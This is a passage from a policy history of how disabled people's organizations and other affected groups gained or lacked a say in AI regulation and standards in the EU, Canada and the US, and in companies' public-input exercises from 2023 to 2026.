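The published standard deals largely with automated decision tools that came before large language models. In March 2026, Accessibility Standards Canada's board approved the scope of a further standard on generative and "physical" AI, according to that month's *Record of Decisions of the Board of Directors’ Regular Meeting*. A standard on AI authoring tools is also under way.

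### What the EU's AI Act gave disability organizations

The European Disability Forum, an umbrella group of disabled people's organizations, campaigned alongside digital rights groups while the EU negotiated its AI Act between 2021 and 2024. The table compares their main demands with the final law.

| Subject | What they wanted | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | A requirement for every AI system | A requirement for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring (Article 16), and voluntary codes for the rest (Article 95) |
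| Emotion recognition | A complete ban | A ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5) |
| Impact assessments | A duty to involve the people affected | Public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights (Article 27), but need not involve anyone |
| Redress | Strong remedies, and a right for organizations to act for the people harmed | Anyone can complain to a national authority (Article 85), and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions (Article 86) |

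The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's disability to distort their behavior in a way that causes significant harm.

Emotion recognition worries disabled people because software that infers emotions from a face or voice can easily misjudge someone whose disability affects either. The EU AI Act's partial ban covers workplaces and educational institutions, where a wrong reading could lose someone a job or lower their grade, but not places such as shops or border crossings.

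The organizations nearly won a larger role in impact assessments. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a text that would have required most users of high-risk systems to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible. The final compromise moved this to the preamble, making it a suggestion rather than a requirement. An agency can therefore assess how a system for allocating home care will affect disabled people's rights without consulting any disabled people.

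The EU itself joined the Convention, so Article 4(3) requires it to consult disabled people. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that the Convention was too general for judges to use in deciding whether an EU law is valid. European disability organizations therefore can't expect a court to strike down part of the AI Act for lack of consultation, as Mexico's Supreme Court did with state laws.

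### The Advisory Forum

The Act creates a permanent Advisory Forum to give outside advice to the European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit. A separate Scientific Panel of experts advises on general-purpose models. The Commission took applications for the Forum until September 2025 and then said little for months.

On 29 April 2026, 30 organizations and five individuals complained to the head of the Commission's AI Office in a letter that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law organized and published (ECNL, 2026). The signatories included the European Disability Forum, the European Council of Autistic People and the Swedish Disability Rights Federation. They said they had asked repeatedly about the timetable without getting a proper answer. They argued that without the advisory forum, an organization needed good contacts and an office near Brussels to have any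 influence, which shut out many groups that represent the people most at risk. They also pointed out that groups with uncertain funding can't keep staff free for a process with no dates.

The Commission announced the members on 1 June, nine months after applications closed. Because there were more than 700 applications, officials had presumably done most of the work before the letter arrived, though they may have finished sooner because of it.

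ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) notes that the delay caused the Forum to miss work in the first half of 2026 on the guidelines for banned and high-risk systems and on the "AI Omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act. General Comment 7 says consultation should start early enough to affect the final text, but consultation with the Forum on these texts never started.

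The Forum has 174 appointed members. ECNL counted 36, about a fifth, from organizations registered as non-profits, and concluded that groups working for rights and the public interest had too few seats. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The count makes an imbalance likely but doesn't prove it, because registration is a crude measure of that balance. A trade association can be a non-profit, and an academic with no commercial interest may work for an institution that isn't registered as one. The count also doesn't show how many members come from disabled people's organizations. The Act reserves no seats for them.

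The Advisory Forum writes opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once, and elect two co-chairs.

The Forum's most useful right is to be consulted on technical standards. The law presumes that a company complies with the Act if it follows the official European standards, so the people who write the standards largely decide what the Act means in practice. The Commission must consult the Forum before asking the standards bodies to write a standard, and when drafting its own specifications. The Forum can therefore give advice at the start of the process, when the Access Board's committees had the most influence. But the three European standards bodies are also permanent members of the Forum,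 as are the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. The Commission can also ignore the Forum's advice without explaining why.

The Forum's members adopt their own rules of procedure but had not yet done so by early July. A consensus rule would give a minority bargaining power, as it did on the Access Board's committees. Under majority voting, the non-profits could not pass anything without allies from companies or universities, and they would at least need the right to attach a dissenting opinion.

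### CERMI's demands on agents and companions

At the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Spanish Committee of Representatives of Persons with Disabilities (CERMI) presented proposals on two kinds of AI that hardly existed when the EU began drafting the Act. Discapnet published CERMI's own account two days later as *El CERMI pide a la Unión Europea una inteligencia artificial accesible* (2026).

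An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as filling in forms or dealing with messages. CERMI thinks agents could be very helpful to disabled people, but it wants users to be able to control what an agent does in their name, through tools they can operate. Ed Roberts insisted on much the same relationship with his attendants. CERMI is more worried about agents used by the organizations disabled people deal with, which may influence decisions about benefits, jobs or support. It asked for explanations people can understand, ways to complain, and real human oversight. It also wants evaluators to test the combined effects of systems made up of several agents, and to include disabled people in the tests. It wants public services to keep human staff and non-digital channels.

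AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. CERMI objected to designs that simulate feelings to prolong a conversation, put emotional pressure on users who try to leave, or make them pay to continue a relationship they have become attached to. The Act's ban on exploiting a disability might already cover the worst of these designs, but only where the harm is significant.

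CERMI also said that protections should apply to how companies design AI companions, and should not restrict who can use them. A rule against manipulative design protects everyone and takes no decisions away from disabled people. Keeping people with intellectual disabilities off a manipulative chatbot, or letting a guardian decide whether they can use it, would bring back the loss of legal capacity that disabled people fought during the treaty talks.

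CERMI's account doesn't mention any reply from the Commission or other members. The Commission is consulting the public until 15 January 2027 on the template for the Article 27 impact assessments. CERMI wants the template to cover accessibility, reasonable accommodation, independent living and respect for a person's own wishes. It also wants disabled people's organizations to help draft such guidance from the start. If the template included a question about whom officials had consulted, the organizations could regain in practice some of what they lost in the negotiations. Comparing the draft with the final version will be a more concrete test of whether the Commission listened to them.

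### The United States

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI encouraged the Access Board to consult disabled people about AI, particularly systems that use gaze, gait or hand movements to identify or judge someone. In 2024 the Board agreed to work with the American Association of People with Disabilities and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and held public hearings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

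None of the Access Board's completed or planned rules deals with AI, but its January 2026 budget document lists a place on a National Institute of Standards and Technology working group that coordinates federal work on AI standards. In the same document, the Board concedes that Europe's digital accessibility requirements have overtaken the American ones, although the United States and Europe had largely aligned the two in 2017. Unlike its work on airport changing tables, the Board's work on AI rested only on an executive order, so no one could sue to make the Board finish it.

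### How much say these arrangements give

The table places the formal arrangements on the scale from the first section of this history.

| Arrangement | Degree of say | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's standards board | Votes on strategy and on what to recommend | Yes, within the organization, but the cabinet chooses who votes |
| Canada's AI technical committee | A share in approving the text | Yes, over the wording, but the standard itself is voluntary |
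| Risk thresholds set "with" disability organizations | Possibly a veto, if "with" means by agreement | No, unless the government adopts the standard |
| Canadian accessibility plans | Commenting, which the organization must invite | The invitation is, but the organization can ignore the advice |
| EU Advisory Forum | Seats, with no vote on the Commission's decisions | The Commission must ask about standards, but need not answer |
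| Complaints under the AI Act | A request that a national authority investigate | Only partly, because the authority decides what to do |
| Access Board's place on the federal working group | A seat for an agency, not for disabled people | No |

Disabled people have the most control over the Canadian standard, which is voluntary, and the least over the European text, which binds companies. This is probably because a government can more easily let others write a document if it still decides whether the document becomes law. A future minister could give the Canadian standard more force by adopting it as it stands. Before then, a company that sells AI to banks may find the standard's requirements in a contract, because the standard calls for buyers to include them in their purchasing terms.

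### Two experiments with photographs

Microsoft researchers gave disability organizations control over a collection of photographs. Image generators often depict disabled people badly, for instance by showing them as sad or helpless or by getting their equipment wrong. Common automated measures of image quality can make this worse because they sometimes give good scores to images with mistakes, such as a braille display that looks like a sheet of paper.

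*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes three months of work with Little People of America, the Short Stature Society of Kenya and Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa. The researchers chose people with dwarfism and people with vision impairments because two disability experts had found the most defects in images of these groups in an earlier internal test, which used 662 prompts covering ten kinds of disability. Microsoft paid each organization to decide what good representation meant and to assemble a library of 400 captioned photographs. To help, the researchers built software that suggested prompts, evaluated generated images, and let people start from pictures instead of abstract definitions.

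The organizations found that they had to negotiate what counted as good representation and keep revising it. Members disagreed, and they had to choose between showing life as it is and showing life as they would like it to be. Their choices also had to meet AI's technical requirements, such as enough images and a balanced mix. The researchers preferred working with organizations to recruiting individuals, partly because blind people in Kenya and in the United States may want the world to see different things. The researchers acknowledged that power within an organization may be uneven.

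The organizations had real authority over the libraries, and a staff member from each is a co-author of the study. But the study did not change any image generator. The libraries are meant to support better tests and later adaptation of models, and the models' developers decide whether to use them.

The second study, *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens once such photographs are public. People have already used image generators to create fictitious influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content. The researchers worked with the same three organizations to write licenses for their libraries. They interviewed each organization's project lead for about 90 minutes, taught all three a 90-minute class on copyright and open data, and then spent an hour with each building a license from a worksheet. Each project lead chose one of two standard Creative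 Commons licenses as a base and added clauses on credit, permitted uses, forbidden uses and the community's values. The worksheet's list of uses to forbid included pornography and surveillance.

The organizations governed their data largely through trust, long relationships and memories of past harm, which ordinary licenses don't capture. The worksheet made the legal choices easier to understand, and the leads used it to set out restrictions for particular industries and demands for respectful treatment. They still worried about how anyone would monitor or enforce the terms.

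The evidence is limited. Only three people took part in the main activities, and the researchers who designed the worksheet also evaluated it. The two studies share several authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. One of the three project leads represented a community they didn't belong to.

A license is one of the strongest tools here in principle, because a copyright holder can sue someone who breaks its terms, but it is hard to enforce. An organization would first have to discover that a developer had trained a model on its photographs, and then pay for a lawsuit. It could still lose if the law allowed the training without permission. The worksheet may add another problem, because one of its two base licenses, CC0, gives up all rights in a work. A license that starts from CC0 and then forbids surveillance contradicts itself, and a judge might well enforce only the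 waiver.

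## Who has a say in frontier AI standards, 2023 to 2026

Disabled people's organizations could usually cite a statute or a treaty when they asked for a place in rule-making, but people affected by frontier AI have very little to cite. Between 2023 and 2026 the European Union, two American states and the AI companies wrote rules for the most capable models, and none of them reserved a vote for the people those models affect. The strongest right anyone gained is the ordinary right to comment on regulations if New York's new AI office writes any, and the office has to respond to those comments.

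### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act contains only brief rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. A code of practice fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

The Act says only that the European Commission's AI Office "may" encourage stakeholders to take part in writing the code, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted, so outsiders had no guaranteed role. The AI Office did more than the Act required, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts, who led four working groups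 and wrote the text. Participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks, and the European Commission counted 354 written submissions on the first draft.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025. The comment period for the second draft ran over Christmas to 15 January. The third draft appeared weeks late and without notice, and participants had until 30 March to respond. A large company can assign a team to meet deadlines like these, but many of the non-profits had one or two people following the whole process.

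Companies that develop the models also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, investigated these workshops with the German group LobbyControl. Its report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, said that 15 American companies were on the invitation list, nearly half the total. Some 350 other organizations were not invited. In the meetings those organizations could attend, participants submitted questions beforehand through a polling tool, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, but they could react with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

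Participants also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. By contrast, the Access Board printed the names of its committee's members in the rule they worked on.

The European Commission denied that anyone had received "structural favouring". Its spokesperson said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier announcement that it would invite model providers to special workshops with the chairs and share high-level minutes with everyone else. The campaigners' sources said they never received the minutes.

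The EU held separate workshops for model developers, so nobody from civil society was there to question a company's claim that something was impossible. By contrast, the Access Board put manufacturers and disability groups on the same committee, where each side could hear and answer the other's claims. The EU had some reason to separate them, since the companies know how their models work and what a test would cost, and the Act makes them the main participants and gives everyone else a supporting role. Google also complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true of the mailing list.

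### A risk that became optional

In the second draft, the systemic risks that companies had to assess and reduce included large-scale, illegal discrimination, for example by a model that many employers use to screen job applicants. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for this risk to become optional, according to lobby papers that the campaigners obtained. In the third draft, the experts moved it to a list of other risks "for potential consideration".

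The order of events suggests that lobbying worked but doesn't prove it. The experts could have reached the same conclusion on their own, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and much smaller systems can discriminate too. Critics thought the change went beyond interpretation, and their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), to the responsible commissioner, called it "undemocratic" to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that if a developer didn't select an optional risk, it could argue that it owed no information about that risk to the companies building products on its model.

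Reporters Without Borders, which wanted rules to protect access to reliable news, left the process after the third draft. Others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them. One participant told the campaigners, "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it".

The final code restored part of what the third draft had removed. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify their model's systemic risks. But only four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company makes the first judgment on whether discrimination counts. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final draft and that model providers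 had also won "important concessions" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). If he is right about the lawmakers' role, people at risk of discrimination owed the improvement more to elected politicians than to their own place in the process.

### Complaints about the code, and the Scientific Panel

The campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. The consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments, which gave them some influence over what the experts read. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award during the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups took this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A professor of public management whom they had consulted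 said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, but that they could be a political problem even if they were legal.

A later complaint showed how hard it is to get a single provision corrected. A member of the European Parliament pointed out that the Act requires companies to keep information on their models' energy use, while the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission answered that it could only judge the code as a whole. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*) and closed it in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An ombudsman can't order a change, and this complainant was a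 lawmaker with staff.

The European Commission has a formal channel for complaints that a model breaks the rules. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel as a route for "downstream providers", meaning companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. A job applicant rejected by a recruitment firm that licensed a faulty model can't use the channel, although the firm can. The applicant may be able to complain to a national authority about the recruitment system.

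On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise on general-purpose models, including their systemic risks and how to evaluate them. The experts serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then investigate. This is probably the most useful power any outsiders have over frontier AI in Europe. But the Commission picked the members for their expertise and their independence from AI companies, and they do not represent any group. An affected group that found evidence of harm would have to persuade the experts to take it up. The separate Advisory Forum, where a few disability organizations sit, cannot send these alerts.

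### The European AI committee

The AI Act allows a formal European standard to eventually replace the code. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have run a joint AI committee, JTC 21, since 2021. It has so far worked on high-risk systems and not on frontier models as such, but it is still the best evidence of who would write a European frontier standard.

The committee doesn't publish its members' names. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found 143 people described as members, by themselves or by others, on LinkedIn and in other public sources.

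| Background | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete, since the European Commission spoke of more than 200 experts, and people who advertise their committee work may differ from those who don't. But in January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry was still the majority. By February 2026, in a reply to the Ombudsman, it was citing a survey of the committee's working groups in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half the experts. It conceded in the same reply that it had no official statistics.

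The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. Someone who advises technology companies could fairly describe themselves as independent in a survey, while the campaigners would count them with business. Outsiders can't check this, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login and consultants don't have to say who pays them.

Headcount matters in the working groups because they work by consensus. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. One expert described hearing people from seven countries say much the same thing, then learning that they all had the same line manager.

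National standards bodies cast the formal votes, and each takes its position from a committee in its own country. Industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees when the campaigners counted. Civil society accounted for 4 percent of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. Most members aren't active. An official in one country said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present their committee's agreed position, but delegation leaders also help to shape it.

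EU law gives organizations representing small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers a place on the European committee, but it has no equivalent category for disabled people or people subject to automated decisions. The four organizations receive public money but have no vote. On average, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) gets €366,000 a year and the consumer body gets €1.37 million, and both sums must cover standards for every industry, not just AI. Other participants generally pay a membership fee to a national body and their own travel costs. One non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to the documents.

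These groups still have some influence. The small-business organization chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and the ETUC leads a task group on making the committee more inclusive. Having even one participant who will object can matter. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had defined risk to include risk to an organization's own objectives. An expert who sat on both committees said this would have let companies weigh profit against human rights, and that nobody had challenged it at ISO. It became an issue only in the European committee, where the standard had to support a law. The Commission later ruled that the main ISO standard for AI management did not meet the Act's requirements, partly because of this definition.

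When the work fell behind schedule, the standards bodies gave newcomers fewer chances to take part. In October 2025 they agreed to let drafts skip the final vote if an earlier vote went well, and asked for small groups of "already active experts" to finish the texts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Anyone can still comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but a group that first learned of the committee from the draft would be unlikely to join the experts' discussion of its comments.

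### The complaint about secrecy

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission was overseeing these standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and make the minutes public. It argued that the EU's top court treats official standards as part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who writes them.

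The Commission replied that standards become part of EU law only once it has published a reference to them, so the court's rulings don't apply to drafts and minutes. On that reasoning, people gain a right to read the text only when they can no longer influence it. The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which exclude people with a conflict of interest, because it said they would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. This is a good objection to the conflict rule, but it doesn't explain why the companies' names should be secret. The Commission did say that disclosure could affect the standards bodies' business model. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work but have no vote.

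The European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not yet decided whether the public interest could require disclosure of lists and minutes. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission was monitoring the work and reviewing the results, but suggested ways it could push the standards bodies to be more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission can decline the suggestions.

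### ISO and the American standards institute

Only national standards bodies can vote at ISO, and each country has one vote. The American National Standards Institute holds the United States' vote and relies on a committee whose member organizations pay to belong. ISO runs its AI committee jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. When Corporate Europe Observatory looked at the committee, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm led it. Company employees had edited six of seven international AI standards with a named editor.

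The only measured breakdown of ISO participants that the campaigners could find came from a 2004 study of its standards in general. Industry and consultants made up half of the participants, and non-governmental organizations made up 3 percent. These figures predate ISO's AI committee, so they are a poor guide to who takes part in it. People who attend both the ISO committee and its European counterpart said the ISO one was less diverse. The four publicly funded European groups have no automatic right to attend the ISO committee, and a former consumer representative said that taking part would double the resources they need.

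The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, writes voluntary guidance, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with the companies that make them. In January 2025, NIST published a second draft of its guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models and gave the public two months to comment. Commenting is free and requires no membership, so taking part is much easier than at ISO. But because the guidance isn't binding, NIST has no legal duty to answer the comments, and a person who is unhappy with the result has nothing to challenge in court.

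### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This definition leaves out most of the harms disability organizations complain about, such as losing a job or a benefit because of a faulty system.

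The public had some input before the law passed. Academics advising Newsom at his request took comments on a draft report in spring 2025, and legislators held their usual hearings. Now that it has passed, the law gives affected people little say. Members of the public can report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaking the law, up to $1 million for each violation. Employees who work on these risks can sue if their company retaliates against them for raising concerns. People injured by a model can still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, but they can't use those laws to challenge a weak framework before they are injured.

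SB 53 reserves seats for people who stand to lose from AI, but not on any body that sets safety rules. It provides for a 14-member group to plan a public computing cluster, with three seats for unions whose members AI affects and three for groups such as consumer advocates. For the yearly review of which companies the safety rules should cover, the state must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The list is only illustrative, but it does not include affected people.

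New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act also leaves penalties to the Attorney General and gives individuals no right to sue a developer for breaking it. But it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. New York's general law on administrative procedure would then require the office to publish a proposal, take comments and issue an assessment of them. On this history's scale, that is commenting with a duty to answer, and it is binding. People injured by a regulation could also challenge it in state court. These rights depend on the office choosing to write regulations, which it doesn't have to do.

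### Bills before Congress

By late 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to regulate frontier AI that treat affected people very differently. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer in federal court under product liability rules. A separate bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would require developers to put advanced systems through a government testing program before release. Testing might prevent harm, but officials would decide what to test for.

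Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). People who expected the model to harm them would therefore depend on the government to bring the case. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough". A broad version could remove the right to comment in New York before anyone had used it.

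### What companies asked the public

A company's own framework still governs most decisions about testing and releasing its frontier models. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks under its framework, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of an important change to their frameworks, but they don't have to consult anyone before making the change.

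Companies have consulted the public on a different subject, how a chatbot should answer. Anthropic did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans, selected to match the country by age, sex, income and region, voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They trained one small model on it and another on Anthropic's own list.

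The two lists overlapped by about half. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and included a principle that an AI should be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. The researchers had chosen the opening statements, removed duplicates and rewritten the results as principles, so they also shaped the public's list.

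In March 2024 Anthropic took only one principle from the experiment, encouraging respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Disabled people's organizations hadn't negotiated the principle, and the participants had no way to insist on it. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole list of principles with a much longer document written by its own staff, who had asked outside experts for comments.

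In OpenAI's exercise, published in August 2025 as *Collective alignment*, more than 1,000 people in many countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. Researchers had a model rank the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and looked for places where the two rankings differed. They turned the differences into proposed amendments. OpenAI added some to the Model Spec, put off others and rejected the rest, and explained why. This was closer than Anthropic's exercise to the way an agency answers public comments, but OpenAI did it voluntarily and decided alone which objections were good. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not train a second model for comparison, so it is harder to tell how much the public's input changed the answers people get.

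A far bigger exercise followed in December 2025, when Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask roughly 81,000 Claude users what they hoped for and feared from AI. It published the findings in March 2026. Everyone in the sample used Claude, so the exercise could miss people who are affected by AI but don't use chatbots, such as someone whose benefits an agency cuts with the help of a model. The interviews were also opinion research, and participants had no proposed rule to accept or reject.

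None of the three exercises asked the public when a model is too dangerous to release, which is the main thing a frontier framework is used to decide.

### The routes compared

| Route | Who takes part | Strongest say for affected people | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Expert chairs, model providers and about 350 other organizations | Commenting, by invitation | A complaint to the Ombudsman, who can't order changes |
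| EU Scientific Panel | 60 experts chosen by the Commission | None of their own | None |
| European AI committee | National bodies vote; four publicly funded interests attend | Seats without a vote, for consumers and workers; commenting for everyone | A complaint to the Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight |
| ISO | National bodies vote | A place on a national committee, usually for a fee | None |
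| NIST guidance | Agency staff, and anyone who comments | Commenting | None |
| California's SB 53 | Companies write frameworks; the Attorney General enforces the law | Reporting an incident | None under the law, except for employees who suffer retaliation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office and the Attorney General | Commenting with a duty to answer, if the office writes regulations | A court challenge to a regulation |
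| AI LEAD Act, if Congress passes it | Courts and injured people | A right to sue after harm | Damages |
| Company frameworks | The company | None so far; the surveys covered chatbot behavior | None |

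## Which parts of the model carry over to frontier AI

The disability rights model works much better for groups like authors and disabled users than for dangers that everyone shares. Disabled Americans won influence over federal rules because they had their own organizations, understood barriers that officials didn't, and could cite a statute, occupy an office and keep campaigning for years. Some groups affected by frontier AI have several of these advantages. Authors have unions and copyright law, for example, and workers can strike. But the most capable models also create risks for everyone, such as a cyberattack on the power grid, and no single group can claim to be the affected party for those.

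### Groups that can organize

The Rolling Quads lived on one campus, and the residents who started People First lived in one institution, but people affected by AI have often never met. A job applicant screened out by a model may not learn that the employer used one, let alone find the other applicants it rejected.

*Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) describes three mismatches between commercial AI and community participation. Companies calculate who their public is, while communities identify themselves. Companies also develop AI centrally, whereas participation is local. Finally, companies treat public input as a means to an end, but communities value participation for its own sake. The paper calls these tensions "not irresolvable but contingent". Companies invested heavily to make their systems work everywhere, and participation would need similar investment.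 The campaign to save the Section 504 rules supports this view, because it depended on independent living centers and parents' groups that already existed around the country.

The groups with a present stake in frontier AI differ a lot in what they have to work with.

| Group | Its own organizations | What it knows first-hand | Law it can already cite | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled users | Many, with long experience of rule-making | Which systems fail, and for whom | Disability discrimination law and, in countries that joined it, the Convention | Lawsuits and protest |
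| Children and parents | Parents' groups, but few that children run | How a chatbot treats a child over months of use | Product liability and consumer protection law | Lawsuits, and parents' votes |
| Workers | Unions, in some industries | What a system does to a job | Labor law and union contracts | Strikes |
| Authors | Guilds and unions | What their work is worth and how others use it | Copyright | Lawsuits, and refusing to license |
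| Data laborers, who label and rate material for training | Few | What goes into a model, and under what conditions | Labor law where they live | Stopping work, if the developer can't easily replace them |
| Everyone, for catastrophic risks | None that could speak for all | Little about the danger, but something about how much risk they would accept | Very little before harm occurs | Votes |

*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) uses legitimacy, power and harm to decide who counts as a stakeholder. For a tool that helps diagnose cancer, pathologists are legitimate and powerful stakeholders, and patients qualify because a wrong result could kill them. A standards body should probably give most weight to harm, since powerful groups usually get included without help. Meg Young, who led a paper on participation and scale, likewise recommends starting with the people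 most affected.

Children raise some of the same problems as people with profound disabilities. Parents can describe how a chatbot affected their child, but their interests can differ from the child's, as when a parent wants to read a teenager's conversations and the teenager wants privacy. Six young disabled people spoke for themselves during the 2006 treaty talks, though they represented Save the Children, a charity run by adults.

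### What affected people know

Someone of short stature can tell the Access Board which controls are out of reach, and the Board can turn that into a height limit in inches. It is much harder to turn experience into a rule for a foundation model, which a company trains on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Frontier models are usually foundation models.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews how outsiders already contribute to AI models. Contractors pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Members of the public vote on principles for the model's behavior. Experts try to make the model misbehave, which is called red teaming. The developer decides what to do with these contributions, and the participants have no say in whether to build or release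 the model.

Suresh and colleagues call this limit a "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. First, companies control the models and have little reason to share that control, especially if the law doesn't hold them liable for how the models are later used. Second, because a foundation model is meant for nearly every purpose, developers ask people about abstractions. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions" matters more for a model in general.

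Their remedy adds two layers on top of the foundation model. In the "subfloor", organizations in one field, such as medicine or journalism, share data, audits and rules. In the "surface" layer, the people a particular product affects help decide whether and how to use it. One of their hypothetical cases is a program that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. Patient groups from different communities would pool recordings of their dialects and accents and list the mistakes to look for. A hospital could then start from a speech model that works for those communities, and its patients and staff could still reject the program.

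Some evidence suggests that people can contribute at this level. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff designed an algorithm for allocating food donations. When researchers tested it on past data, it gave higher priority to organizations in poor areas than human decision-makers had. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024), a comment on an OpenAI program that funded methods for gathering public input, also argues for participation on a smaller scale.

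Involving people at the product level draws on what they know best, but it also moves them away from the decisions that a frontier standard governs. For example, patients who have checked a transcription program know no more than anyone else about whether its underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

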